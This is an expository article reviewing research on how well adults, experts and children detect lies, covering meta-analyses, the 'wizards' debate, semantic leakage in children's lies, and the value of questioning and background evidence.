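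Parents caught only 8% of their children's lies when they had nothing but the child's words and manner to go on. At home, they can also ask a sibling, check the biscuit tin or wait for a report from school, so the experiment does not measure how many lies they catch there. It does show that familiarity with a child's manner added little or nothing, and that affection or trust made parents much less willing to accuse. Evans and colleagues also found that all three groups were 70% to 76% confident in their judgments, so the parents had little reason to suspect that they were missing almost all of the lies.

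### Are the experiments unfair to adults?

The most natural objection to these experiments is that they give adults too little information to judge whether a child is lying, and Gongola accepts part of this. Many of the interviews consisted of yes-or-no questions and lasted only seconds, and most did not show how the child behaved when there was no reason to lie.

But adults haven't reliably detected lies better in longer interviews. The students in Warren and colleagues' experiment read accounts hundreds of words long, and the students who compared children with adults watched five-minute interviews. Both groups scored about 50%. Domagalski and colleagues found that adults did no better with children's answers to open questions than with answers to closed ones. But the adults saw only four children, chosen because they had denied everything throughout, so these children were probably better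 liars than most.

*Deceit and facial expression in children*, one of the experiments in the meta-analysis, is more encouraging. It reports that 104 adults were right 66.5% of the time about whether children were lying when the children had to invent stories on the spot. The researchers had chosen videos in which even the lies sounded reasonable, so they suspect that the adults picked up on something other than the content. But the study used only four children, all girls, and accuracy depends so much on who is being judged that four others might have produced a very different score.

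The low stakes are harder to dismiss. Many children in these experiments lied because an adult had asked them to, and had no reason to feel guilty or afraid. In the temptation experiments, children chose to lie about something they weren't supposed to do, and adults were no better at detecting those lies. Still, lying about peeking at a toy is much less serious than making a false accusation in court. Higher stakes might make liars more nervous, but would probably make many honest children more nervous too. The thesis cites one experiment in which adults were less accurate about stressful events than about ordinary ones, so there is no strong reason to expect serious lies to be easier to spot.

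Excessive trust doesn't keep adults from using an otherwise good ability to detect children's lies. Domagalski and colleagues showed adults videos in which children denied that a toy had broken. In the first study, adults recognized 62% of the true denials and 43% of the false ones. In the second, the researchers told a new group that exactly two of the four children were lying, and reminded them before each judgment. The bias toward believing the children disappeared, and the adults caught more lies. But they also doubted more honest children, and their overall accuracy didn't improve.

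Adults' inferences about an interview can make them worse at detecting a child's lies. In the putative confession instruction, the interviewer tells a child that the suspect has already told everything and wants the child to tell the truth. Gongola, Scurich and Lyon (2018), in *Effects of the putative confession instruction on perceptions*, showed interviews to 299 adults and found that the adults were worse at recognizing false denials when the child had heard this instruction. They apparently assumed that it would make children honest. Although this assumption is reasonable, the children who still deny everything after hearing the instruction may include some of the most determined liars.

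Background information has helped more than any difference between observers. O'Connor, Lyon and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond 50%*, told some of their 400 participants what misdeed a child might be hiding and how an adult might have coached the child. These participants were significantly more accurate than those who saw the same full interview without this background, but they also became too ready to judge children as liars. A further 100 participants, given simpler information about coaching, were slightly less accurate but still well above chance, and they didn't show this bias. The information helped because it taught adults what to look for in these interviews, not because it made them more intelligent.

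### Clues that most adults miss

Software can measure expressions that people overlook, so it can help show whether adults score badly at detecting children's lies because there are few clues or because they miss them.

*Identifying liars through automatic decoding of children's facial expressions* (Bruer, Zanette and colleagues, 2019) used software to measure emotions in children's faces. The measurements were 73% accurate at distinguishing children who lied about breaking a toy from children who hadn't broken one. The liars showed more surprise and fear. If the study had equal numbers of liars and honest children, and the method works as well on new children, the best possible observer of those faces would be right at least 73% of the time. Adults who score near 50% on similar recordings would then be missing a lot of the information in children's faces.

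Some measurements don't capture the clues that adults use to detect children's lies. Serras Pereira, Cozijn and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing a Perceptual and an Automated Vision-Based Method for Lie Detection*, filmed children of 6 and 7 playing a game that involved answering questions about a hidden object. Twenty students watched silent clips and did better than chance at telling which children were lying. Software that measured how much the children moved found no significant difference between honest and lying children, yet the students tended to think that children who moved more were lying. Their success must have come from some other clue, probably in the face, where eye-tracking showed that observers mostly looked.

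Children's speech may mislead adults in a similar way. *Maltreated and non-maltreated children's truthful and dishonest reports* reviews earlier research showing that adults use fewer words like "I" and "me" when they lie, as if to distance themselves from the lie. In several studies, however, children who lied used more of these words. An adult who judges a child by how other adults lie could therefore mistake the child's lies for truth, and vice versa.

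If adults are missing useful clues, teaching them one should help. In *Training Humans to Detect Children's Lies Through their Facial Expressions*, O'Connor, Bruer and colleagues (2025) trained adults to look for surprise in very short clips, because automated analysis had found that children who have been asked to lie are more likely to look surprised when they hear the first question about the event. The trained adults detected lies at above-chance rates, and a revised version of the training improved accuracy further. But they consistently judged too many children to be lying, perhaps because a question can surprise an honest child too.

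## Are experts or more intelligent people better at detecting lies?

Most of the experiments with children measure how much the sender matters. To test the common assumption that more capable observers catch more lies, researchers need to compare adults who judge the same senders.

Bond and DePaulo collected 206 documents in which 24,483 observers judged 6,651 statements. Accuracy varied little around the average of 54%. Among 292 groups of observers who classified statements as truths or lies, the best group scored 73% and the worst 31%, but fewer than one in seven scored above 60%. The extreme scores came from small studies. In the largest study, 161 people made 10,304 judgments and were right 54.3% of the time.

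This average does not rule out a talented minority. If nine people in ten were guessing and the tenth was right 90% of the time, the average would also be 54%.

### How much do observers differ?

Bond and DePaulo addressed this in a second meta-analysis, *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), which covered 247 groups of observers. The main difficulty is luck. Suppose that everyone has exactly the same ability and is right about each statement with probability 0.54. On a test with *n* statements, their scores will still have a standard deviation of

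√(0.54 × 0.46 / *n*)

In a typical test with 16 statements, this is 12.5 percentage points. Even if all observers were equally able, more than one in six would get at least 11 right and look like a good lie detector.

The effect of luck shrinks as the test gets longer, to about 5 points with 100 statements and half a point with 10,000, but real differences in ability don't shrink. Bond and DePaulo therefore compared tests of different lengths. They plotted the standard deviations against 1/√*n*, fitted a straight line, and extended it to where 1/√*n* is zero, which represents an infinitely long test. The spread that remains there should be due to real differences.

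Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, used this method to predict how widely scores should vary on their own tests. The predictions were 14 points for 12 statements and 11.57 points for 18. Both fit the equation

standard deviation = 0.80 + 45.7/√*n*

so almost all of the spread on tests this short is luck. The same correction works for senders if *n* is the number of observers who judge each one. Bond and DePaulo's corrected standard deviations are:

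| What differs between people | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Observer's ability (share of verdicts that are right) | 0.80 |
| Observer's credulity (share of statements believed) | 5.13 |
| Sender's detectability (share of observers who judge the sender correctly) | 5.49 |
| Sender's credibility (share of observers who believe the sender) | 11.58 |

Observers differ more than six times as much in how trusting they are as in how accurate they are. Even if intelligence completely determined the ability to detect lies, an observer two standard deviations above average would be right only 55.6% of the time instead of 54%, a gain of 1.6 percentage points. If the correlation between intelligence and ability were 0.3, the gain would be about half a point. An observer would have to judge about 3,900 statements before a 1.6-point advantage could be distinguished from luck at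 two standard errors.

Other results in the meta-analysis suggest that the tests hardly measure a stable skill. Law and colleagues reported that the internal consistency of observers' accuracy was 0.13, while researchers usually want about 0.70. Observers who were better at recognizing lies were no better at recognizing truths (a correlation of −0.09).

The figure of 0.80 may be somewhat too low. Luck and real differences combine as variances, so a modest difference in ability barely widens the spread of scores on a short test, and a straight line fitted mostly to short tests will tend to underestimate that difference. Larger experiments provide a check. In the one that Levine, Daiku and Masip reanalysed, each person judged about 390 answers, eight from each of 49 others. The standard deviation between observers was 3 points. Luck alone would produce about 2.5, which implies a standard deviation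 of roughly 1.7 from real differences. Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2023), in *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, analysed over 45,000 judgments and attributed less than 0.01% of the variation in accuracy to the observers. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a point at most.

The true figure is probably between half a point and two points. Even at two points, an observer two standard deviations above average would be right only 58% of the time.

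### Police officers, judges and clinicians

Experience with lies doesn't seem to make people much better at detecting them. Bond and DePaulo counted as experts anyone whose job exposes them to lies, including police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. In 19 studies where experts and non-experts judged the same statements, the experts did worse by 0.025 standard deviations, which isn't a significant difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.105 to 0.055, and even the upper end would be only a tiny advantage for experts.

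Across all the studies, including those with only one kind of observer, experts were right 54.5% of the time and non-experts 53.3%. But the two groups mostly judged different senders under different conditions. After adjusting for factors such as the senders' motivation and whether observers could see and hear them, Bond and DePaulo found a gap of only half a percentage point.

Experts do seem slightly more suspicious. Across the studies, they believed 52% of statements, while non-experts believed 56%, but the difference was smaller and not significant when both groups judged the same statements. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people who have often been lied to at work may be less reluctant to call someone a liar. They also point out that the experts rarely judged their peers, while student observers usually watched other students.

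Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, reached the same conclusion from 108 studies with 16,537 participants. Police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than students. These professionals may rarely get the feedback they need to improve.

### Education and measured intelligence

Aamodt and Custer found that accuracy in detecting lies was not significantly related to education, experience, age, sex or confidence. The correlation with education was only 0.03, but this is weak evidence by itself because it comes from four groups of observers.

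Law and colleagues tested intelligence more directly by giving 126 first-year psychology students in Sydney tests of general knowledge, vocabulary, verbal analogies and abstract patterns, as well as tests of recognizing emotions in faces and distinguishing sounds. The students then judged 12 recordings of people speaking German. Law and colleagues excluded the three students who were fluent in German, to see whether observers would differ when none of them could follow the words.

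None of the tests predicted accuracy after Law and colleagues corrected for the number of correlations they checked. The students were right 45.4% of the time, significantly worse than guessing, which suggests that some honest speakers looked dishonest and some liars looked sincere.

This experiment couldn't have revealed much of an effect. Scores on the lie-detection test had an internal consistency of only 0.15, so even a perfect relationship between intelligence and the underlying ability would have produced a measured correlation of only about 0.3. The students also didn't understand the language they heard, so they couldn't use their intelligence to notice an implausible story. A second experiment tested 117 German speakers, who were right 55.7% of the time, but too few of them took cognitive tests for a useful comparison.

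The main reason to doubt that intelligence helps people detect lies is therefore that observers differ so little in accuracy. If nobody is much better than anyone else at judging recordings, no trait can make a large difference, however carefully researchers measure it.

### Does training help?

Training can help people who have no special talent. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies comparing trained observers with untrained controls. Training improved overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. That would be roughly four percentage points on a test of 16 statements, where luck alone gives scores a standard deviation of 12.5 points.

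In the eleven studies that allowed separate estimates for lies and truths, trained observers did better on lies by 0.42 standard deviations and on truths by 0.06. They caught more lies without wrongly doubting more honest senders, so the improvement wasn't just due to greater suspicion, unlike some of the gains in the experiments with children.

A four-point gain is larger than the one Bond and DePaulo estimate for an observer two standard deviations above average in ability, but it would still leave a typical observer below 60% accuracy. The gain may also depend on the senders in a training study happening to show the clues that the course teaches.

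### The dispute over "wizards"

The psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman argued that averages hide a few people who are extremely good at detecting lies, whom they called wizards. Ekman's *Wizards of Lie Detection* describes the test they used to look for them, in which observers watched ten people, half of whom were lying. Ekman says tens of thousands of people took the test, including members of American law enforcement and national security agencies, and only about 5% did better than chance. The first wizard he met, J.J. Newberry, trained officers at the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms.

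However, we would expect about 5% even if everyone were guessing. Someone who tosses a coin for each of ten people has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right. If enough people take the test, there will therefore be many apparent wizards by luck alone.

Retesting removes most, but not all, of the people who scored well by luck. Suppose that 10,000 people each have a 54% chance of being right about any sender. About 200 will get at least nine out of ten right on the first test. About 18 of those 200 will then get at least eight right on a second ten-person test, despite having no unusual ability.

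Bond and DePaulo compared the best scores in their data with the best scores that luck would produce if all observers were equally able. The best observers scored 75.7%, slightly below the expected 76.4%, so the top scores gave no sign that some observers were more skilled than others.

This undermines much of the evidence for wizards, but it doesn't prove that there are none. If one person in a thousand were right 80% of the time and everyone else 54%, the standard deviation in ability would be 0.82 percentage points, almost exactly what Bond and DePaulo estimated. Their method can show that large differences are uncommon, but a handful of real experts would hardly change its results.

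*Deception Detection Expertise* (Gary Bond, 2008) gives the strongest evidence that some individuals are expert lie detectors. (Gary Bond is not the Charles Bond who wrote the meta-analyses with DePaulo.) He showed students and law enforcement personnel recordings of paroled felons who were lying or telling the truth. Two correctional officers were over 80% accurate in the first assessment and remained highly accurate when he tested them again, which is much better evidence than one high score. But he picked them out of a larger group because they had done well, and they might be experts on people like those they met at work rather than on liars in general.

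In *A Few Can Catch a Liar* (1999), Ekman, O'Sullivan and Mark Frank reported high accuracy in two law enforcement groups and a select group of clinical psychologists with a special interest in deception. Luck is a less convincing explanation for a group's average than for one person's score, because individuals' lucky guesses tend to cancel out. But a group's score also depends on the senders. Bond and DePaulo note that accuracy of around 70% occurs on tests with few statements, and only for some observers or some tests. They consider random variation the most plausible explanation.

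Some wizards may exist, but they would be hard to find with a ten-person test, and their existence wouldn't support the idea that general ability makes people good at detecting lies. Ekman's wizards stood out for their scores on this one task, and none of this evidence suggests that they were unusually intelligent.

### Why does ability matter so little?

Observers might fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong clues, or because liars give few clues. If observers are looking for the wrong clues, a more capable observer could do much better by learning which ones to use.

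Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, compared the two explanations using the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study judgments under uncertainty. The model treats a sender's behaviour as a set of cues between the truth and the observer's verdict. A cue such as the number of details in a story has one correlation with whether the sender is lying and another with whether observers think so. In its simplest form, leaving out anything the measured cues don't capture, the model says that

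accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ

Here accuracy is the correlation between the observer's verdicts and the truth. *R*ₑ is how well the best combination of the cues predicts lying, and *R*ₛ is how well the cues predict the observer's verdicts. *G* is how closely the observer's way of combining the cues matches the best way. Wrong beliefs about cues would lower *G*, and weak cues would lower *R*ₑ.

People's explanations of how they detect lies suggest that *G* should be terrible. Hartwig and Bond cite a survey of 58 countries in which a liar's gaze was the most frequently mentioned clue in 51. Yet an earlier meta-analysis of 158 possible cues found that neither gaze aversion nor fidgeting is a valid sign of lying, and that most of the cues had little or no relationship with deception. Liars did tend to give fewer details, tell less plausible stories, and speak at a slightly higher pitch.

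But people's verdicts don't follow their stated beliefs very closely. Across 153 groups of observers, eye contact correlated only weakly (−0.15) with being judged a liar. Seeming incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49) had much stronger correlations. Observers also tended to doubt stories with few details (a correlation of −0.37 between detail and perceived lying). This is sensible, because liars do give fewer details (−0.20). Overall, observers used cues similar to those that actually went with lying. Hartwig and Bond conclude that *G* is high and that the main problem is that the cues are weak.

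This helps explain why observers differ so little. If most people already respond to roughly the right signs, a cleverer observer can't gain much by switching to better ones. Observers who use the same signs will also be fooled by the same people.

### There is more evidence than observers use

Weak cues to lying can be more accurate in combination. In *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (2014), Hartwig and Bond pooled data from 144 groups of senders (9,380 people and 26,866 statements) to measure how well researchers could predict lying from two or more cues at once. They included only predictions based on cues chosen in advance and left out machine-learning methods. Average accuracy was nearly 70%.

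If this estimate is sound, the best possible accuracy on such statements is at least about 70%, well above the 54% that observers achieve. Part of the gap may be artificial. Researchers can measure each cue carefully, perhaps by replaying a recording, while an observer hears the statement once. An equation will also look too accurate if researchers test it on the same senders they used to choose its weights.

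Inconsistency could account for much of the rest. When half of the statements are lies and observers call half of them lies, 70% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of 0.40, and 54% to 0.08. If *R*ₑ is 0.40 and *G* is 0.9, then *R*ₛ must be only about 0.22. On these numbers, people respond to the right signs on average, but each verdict depends mostly on something else, such as a passing impression or a guess. This estimate is rough because it combines different sets of studies.

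In Wright and colleagues' game about opinions, players took an average of 6.5 seconds to start speaking when they were going to lie, compared with 4.6 seconds when they were going to tell the truth. Observers could have used this difference as a clue, but their overall accuracy was only 54%. An observer who timed every pause might have done better, though more because of method than intelligence.

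Bond and DePaulo's results also suggest that small changes in access to evidence matter more than who the observer is. Observers were right 50.5% of the time when they watched a silent video and 54% when they could also hear the sender. Written transcripts gave about the same accuracy as recordings with sound, so most of the useful information seems to be in the words. In experiments that compared observers who had previously been exposed to a sender with those who hadn't, the first group was right 55.9% of the time and the second 52.3%. This 3.6-point difference is more than twice the benefit of being two standard deviations above average in ability.

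### Are serious lies easier to see?

Some critics think cues to lying are weak only because laboratory lies are trivial. According to the leakage hypothesis, a liar with a lot to lose feels strong emotions such as guilt and fear, which show involuntarily in the face or voice. If so, a skilled police officer might do well with murder suspects and badly with students lying about their opinions.

Hartwig and Bond found that lies were about equally detectable whether the senders were students or non-students, whether they were motivated or unmotivated, and whether or not they lied with strong emotion. Bond and DePaulo had found something similar for human observers. In experiments that varied motivation directly, lies by motivated senders were slightly easier to detect, but this difference didn't appear when they compared accuracy across the whole literature.

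Motivation makes people look less honest. Observers who saw silent video believed 54% of unmotivated senders and 47% of motivated ones. This effect applies to honest people as well as liars, so looking anxious is poor evidence of guilt. Hartwig and Bond think it's more promising to make liars and honest people behave differently, which an interviewer may be able to do with questions or evidence.

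### Is it the sender or the statement?

Bond and DePaulo's corrected figures suggest that lie detection depends much more on the sender than on the observer. Levine and his colleagues explain this by distinguishing senders who look as honest as they are (matched) from those who don't (mismatched). An anxious person who always looks guilty is easy to judge when lying and hard to judge when telling the truth.

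But in many experiments each sender makes only one statement, so we can't tell whether a lie was easy to detect because of the sender or because of the statement. In Law and colleagues' second experiment, observers were right about one item only 18% of the time and about another 90%. Only one of the senders both lied and told the truth, so this range doesn't show that some people are bad liars in general.

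Volz and colleagues could separate the two because each of their senders made several statements. They reanalysed recordings of 80 students and staff members at Miami University (Young, 2023, *Are some people better liars, or are some lies more convincing?*). Each sender spoke positively and negatively about someone they liked, then did the same for someone they disliked, making two true statements and two lies. Almost 3,000 observers each judged 16 statements.

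The observers were right 51% of the time. They believed 71% of the true statements and 69% of the lies, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Differences between statements explained 21% of the variation in accuracy. Whether the statement was true accounted for 16.8 of those 21 percentage points, as expected from truth bias. Other features of particular statements also affected accuracy, but senders had no overall effect.

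This can be reconciled with Levine's account. If someone always looks honest, observers will judge their truths correctly and their lies incorrectly, so they will be right half the time when the sender tells equal numbers of each. A sender can therefore be unusually good at deceiving people without being unusually hard to judge overall. But Volz and colleagues found only a small tendency for some senders to be more believable than others, much smaller than Bond and DePaulo's figure of 11.58 points suggests.

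It also doesn't fully explain the results of Levine, Daiku and Masip, whose senders each gave four true answers and four false ones. Average accuracy still had a standard deviation of 8 points between senders. If statements varied as much as in Volz and colleagues' data, chance differences in senders' answers and observers' judgments would produce a standard deviation of only about 4 or 5 points. So some people probably are easier to read than others, at least when answering short questions. Volz and colleagues may have missed this because their senders were mostly similar young adults.

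The two studies agree that observers differ little in accuracy. In Volz and colleagues' analysis, differences between observers accounted for 12% of the variation in whether a statement was called a lie and 46% of the variation in confidence, but almost none of the variation in accuracy.

### Do more intelligent people lie better?

A less intelligent liar could be easier to catch even if a more intelligent observer is no better at detecting lies. Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues (2023), in *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?*, tested this with 400 Polish adults. They argued for their real opinion and for the opposite one, on topics such as compulsory vaccination and whether God exists. They spoke about one topic for at least two minutes without preparation, and had at least five minutes to write about another. Three people then read each statement, or its transcript if it was spoken,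 and judged whether it was true.

People who did better on Raven's matrices, an intelligence test that involves completing visual patterns, told more convincing spoken lies. The effect was small, explaining about 3% of the variation in how many readers believed the lie (a correlation of about 0.17). Verbal fluency, working memory and the ability to switch between tasks didn't improve the prediction. Intelligence made no significant difference to written lies, perhaps because everyone had time to plan and edit them.

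Intelligent people may simply sound more credible whether or not they are lying. The statements that readers believed were much longer than the ones they doubted, and more complex and abstract. If intelligent people generally give longer and more complex answers, readers will believe more of their truths and more of their lies, without finding it harder to tell the two apart. Readers saw only transcripts, so the experiment couldn't detect any advantage intelligent people might have in controlling their voice or face.

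Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which 55 people each told two true stories and one false one. It found no relationship between intelligence and the ability to lie. The two results are compatible, because a study of 55 people would miss a correlation of 0.17 about three times out of four. Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 47 papers on children and adolescents, which found a correlation of 0.13 between lying and executive functions, such as self-control and working memory.

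Intelligence may affect how often people lie as well as how convincingly. *More intelligent extraverts are more likely to deceive* (Sarzyńska, Falkiewicz and colleagues, 2017) reports three studies in which participants could choose whether to be honest. The more intelligent extraverts lied more often. The researchers suggest that people who are good at lying are rewarded for it and so learn to do it more. If so, observers who deal with such people face more lies, and slightly more convincing ones, with no better chance of recognizing them.

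## When do questions and evidence expose a lie?

In most of the experiments so far, observers could only watch or read a sender's statements. A follow-up question can make the same senders much easier to judge. The psychologists Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee (2002) left children aged 3 to 7 alone with a hidden toy and told them not to peek. Most children peeked, and many of those denied it. Adults who watched the recordings couldn't tell the liars from the honest children by their behaviour. But the researchers had also asked the children to guess what the toy was, and most of the liars could be identified because they named it.

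In McGill University's newspaper, Trum gives the example of a child who denies looking at the toy, then guesses that it's a red dog. When asked why, the child says, "Because I saw it!"

The question exposed the liars because most of them didn't realize that they had to pretend not to know.

### Why children name the toy

Naming the toy is an example of semantic leakage. *It takes one to know one* (Yeter, Kooi and colleagues, 2025) describes how children learn to avoid it. At around two, some children deny what they did, perhaps without meaning to deceive anyone (a "no" may mean "I wish I hadn't"). At three or four, they also try to look honest, but most still say things that give the lie away. Between six and eight, they begin to fit their lies to what the listener believes and get better at maintaining them.

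Controlling leakage is hard because it takes an extra layer of reasoning. To deny peeking, a child only has to realize that the researcher was out of the room and doesn't know what happened. This is first-order theory of mind, a belief about what someone else believes. To answer the follow-up question without exposing the lie, the child also needs second-order theory of mind, to work out what the researcher thinks the child knows. A researcher who believes the denial will think the child has no idea what the toy is, so the child has to make a guess that someone who hadn't peeked would make.

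Experiments broadly support this account. Yeter and colleagues cite work by Polak and Harris (1999) and Talwar and Lee (2008) that links children's denials to first-order understanding. Talwar, Gordon and Lee (2007) studied the second step in 172 children aged 6 to 11. They left each child alone with the answer to a trivia question. About half looked, and most of those lied about it. Many then revealed their lies when the researchers asked follow-up questions. Older children and those who scored higher on a test of second-order beliefs kept their stories consistent more often.

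These are correlations, and children who are good at reasoning about beliefs tend to have other skills that help a liar, such as holding back the first answer that comes to mind. But age doesn't seem to fully explain the link. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* reports that among 196 children aged 9 to 11, those who better understood how people plan and form their own interpretations were also better at controlling leakage.

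### How much ability does it take to notice a leak?

Adults notice most leaks. In *Semantic Leakage Enables Lie Detection*, Yeter, Kooi and colleagues (2024) gave 125 adults short detective stories that each ended with a suspect's statement. In one, a woman whose wallet has disappeared asks a stranger whether she took it. The stranger replies that nobody would steal anything in such a crowd, "especially not for so little money." The woman hadn't said how much money was in the wallet.

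The adults judged 89% of the suspects who leaked to be guilty, and 18% of those who didn't. This gives a d-prime of about 2.15, compared with 0.20 for the average observer in Bond and DePaulo's review. Age and English proficiency didn't significantly affect accuracy. When guilty suspects used the word "I" but no words about thoughts or feelings, the adults caught 85% of them, compared with about 91% otherwise.

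The stories made the task easier than real lie detection. The researchers wrote a leak into every lie and none into the honest statements, so a perfect reader could have scored 100%. They also dropped one story because its leak was ambiguous, and participants had been right about it only half the time. People are good at using a clear leak, but the experiment didn't measure how often liars provide one.

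The 2025 study tested 128 children, mostly of primary-school age, as observers. In the story, a mother finds a half-eaten apple in her bed and asks her two sons, "Who put something in my bed?" Peter says that he didn't put anything in her bed. Tom says that he didn't put an apple there. 87% of the children picked Tom, and 73% could also explain that he shouldn't have known about the apple. If the other 27% had guessed at random, about 86.5% of all the children would have picked Tom, so those who couldn't explain how Tom gave himself away were probably guessing.

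The observer's ability made a large difference here. Only one of the four five-year-olds explained the leak, but 70% of six-year-olds, 90% of nine-year-olds and every child of 12 or older did. Yeter and colleagues also tested the children's theory of mind with a story about a hidden chocolate bar. Of the children who could explain a character's false belief, 79% explained the leak, compared with 43% of the others. First-order understanding still predicted success after the researchers controlled for age, but second-order understanding did not improve the prediction.

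This suggests that noticing a leak takes less reasoning than avoiding one. The observer has to work out what Tom could know, while Tom has to work out what his mother thinks he knows. If so, an observer no more able than the liar can have an advantage once someone asks the right question. The tasks also require language skills, however, so the evidence for a difference of exactly one layer of reasoning is weak. Extra ability also stops helping the observer early, since a 12-year-old already notices a leak as simple as Tom's and a brilliant adult can't do any better.

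The experiments also gave the observers the suspicious answer, so they didn't have to draw it out with their own questions. In real life, the mother might have asked, "Who put an apple in my bed?" Both boys could then have mentioned the apple without raising suspicion, because she had already mentioned it herself.

### Do open questions expose more lies?

Interviewers often get children to say more by asking open questions, such as "Tell me what happened." To answer one, a liar must remember the real event, decide what to leave out and perhaps invent a replacement, whereas a liar can answer a closed question with "no". We might therefore expect open questions to make lies easier to detect.

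But adults did no better with open questions in the experiment by Domagalski and colleagues on children who denied that a toy had broken. The children were aged 4 to 7 and had played with a man who, in half of the sessions, broke two toys and asked the child to keep it secret. One group of adults saw each child answer open questions, which began with a request to describe everything that happened and continued with about eight requests for more detail. Another group saw the same children answer eight closed questions, such as "Did the airplane break?" The adults found honest children slightly more credible when they answered open questions, but not by enough to improve the adults' verdicts.

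One likely reason is that a child can describe the game at length and leave out the broken toys. The longer answer contains more true statements and no contradiction. "What do you think the toy is?" worked in Talwar and Lee's experiment because liars and honest children had different knowledge, and their answers revealed the difference. "Tell me more about the airplane" gives observers more words but may not reveal such a difference. *The Efficacy of Free-Recall, Cognitive Load, and Closed-Ended Questions* (Wyman, Foster and colleagues, 2019) found that an open question produced longer and more detailed accounts from children aged 6 to 11, some of whom were lying about a possible theft. More detail should help an observer who can check it, but the adults who watched the toy videos had nothing to check it against.

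Closed questions did expose most of the broken toys in an earlier study that Domagalski and colleagues describe, which put children aged 4 to 7 in a similar situation. Fewer than half of the children mentioned the breakage in response to open questions, but about 80% did after closed questions that explicitly mentioned something bad happening. The interviewer needed no skill at reading children to learn the truth from those who admitted it. The remaining 20% were harder cases, like the liars whom Domagalski and colleagues showed to adults. So a question can expose most lies and still leave observers unable to detect the rest.

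Hearing someone question a sender can also make people more inclined to believe the answer, without making them better at telling whether it's true. Levine describes this "probing effect" in *Deception and Deception Detection*. People may assume that a liar would have given themselves away under questioning. Levine adds that strategic questioning, which aims to draw different answers from liars and honest people, can improve accuracy.

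### How people catch lies in everyday life

Most people who catch a lie do so without interviewing anyone. Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues (2002) asked college students to recall a lie they had detected and say how they found out. Most had learned the truth from other people, physical evidence, a confession or something they already knew. They often found out days or months after the lie. *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021) reports that, across four such studies, 82% of the clues people mentioned were of these kinds and 17% concerned the liar's behaviour.

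Memories of lies may be unreliable, so Sánchez and colleagues asked students to fill in an online survey whenever they thought they had caught someone lying. Over ten weeks, 25 students reported 67 lies. They had discovered 41 of them without any prior suspicion, and 83% of the clues that revealed those 41 had nothing to do with behaviour. Nearly half of these non-behavioural clues were physical or documentary evidence. A person may need no special ability to understand such evidence. In the researchers' example, a man's girlfriend tells him that she has to study all weekend, and he later sees a photo of her at a party.

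The students investigated more when they were already suspicious. In about a third of their attempts, they watched for behavioural signs such as nervousness. But of the 19 strategies they described as the most useful for a particular lie, only four relied on behaviour, while 14 aimed to obtain other kinds of information.

One study found a conflicting result. Sánchez and Masip (2020), in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, asked 70 students how lies can be detected and then how they had detected lies themselves. Those who described one particular lie mentioned an average of 3.1 behavioural signs and 1.8 pieces of contextual information, compared with 4.8 and 0.3 when they described their general beliefs. Context was much more prominent in the accounts of actual lies, but students still mentioned behaviour more often. Counting clues may exaggerate the importance of behaviour,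 because a liar can look away, stammer and blush during one lie, while a single photo can be enough to expose it. Still, the result is a reason not to take the 82% too literally.

All of these studies leave out lies that nobody discovered. They also rely on the students' belief that they had caught a liar, so some of the "lies" may have been true. We can infer from them that people who catch a lie usually remember evidence as what exposed it, but not that evidence exposes most lies.

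### What does background knowledge add?

*Content in Context Improves Deception Detection Accuracy*, by J. Pete Blair, Levine and Allison Shaw (2010), tested whether context helps observers detect lies. Some observers saw only an interview, while others also received useful background information about the situation. According to Sánchez and colleagues, observers across eight experiments were right 57% of the time without this information and 75% of the time with it. *Research confirms detection of deception substantially better than chance* (2010), published by Reid, a company that trains interrogators, quotes the researchers as explaining that the senders' nonverbal behaviour was the same across conditions in all but one of the studies, because only the background varied.

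Background information helps people judge whether a story is plausible. If a contestant answers every quiz question correctly and says the quiz was easy, the claim sounds reasonable unless you know that the quiz was almost impossible.

The gain of 18 percentage points is more than ten times the 1.6 points that Bond and DePaulo's estimate implies for an observer two standard deviations above average in ability. But the experimenters chose useful information, so we should expect a smaller gain from a random fact about the situation.

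Some observers already have this knowledge. *Listening, not watching* reports four experiments in which observers familiar with the situation that senders described were better at recognizing both truths and lies. They were more accurate because they paid more attention to what the senders said. Social Science Space's *Putting the detective work in lie detection* (2015) describes an earlier experiment in which college students' accuracy rose from near chance to 69% when the interviews concerned issues on their own campus. Familiarity with the situation could therefore let an observer detect lies better than a more intelligent observer who lacks it.

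More information doesn't always help observers, because useless information can distract them from excellent evidence. Sánchez and colleagues describe an experiment by Bond and others (2013) in which some observers knew what incentive each sender had to lie or tell the truth. Observers who saw only the sender's behaviour were right 51% of the time, those who knew only the incentive were right 97% of the time, and those who had both were right 76% of the time. Watching the sender made observers less likely to rely on the incentive. Incentives outside the laboratory are rarely this informative, since honest people often have a reason to lie too.

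### Can experts question their way to the truth?

The experts in Bond and DePaulo's reviews mostly watched recordings, so they couldn't use any skill they had at asking questions. Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014) therefore let experts conduct the interviews in *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information*. People played a trivia game for money and could look up the answers when the researcher left the room. The experts then had to work out who had cheated.

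In the first experiment, one expert conducted 33 interviews and was right every time. If errors were independent across interviews, we could be 95% confident that the expert's true accuracy in this setting was at least 91%. In the second experiment, five other experts conducted 89 interviews and were right about cheating in 97.8% of them.

The researchers also showed the recordings to students. In the first experiment, 136 students averaged 79.1% accuracy. In the second, 34 students watched 36 of the interviews and averaged 93.6%. Ordinary people therefore had most of the experts' advantage once the experts had done the questioning, so the experts' skill was mainly in getting senders to say something revealing, and much less in interpreting it or noticing subtle signs.

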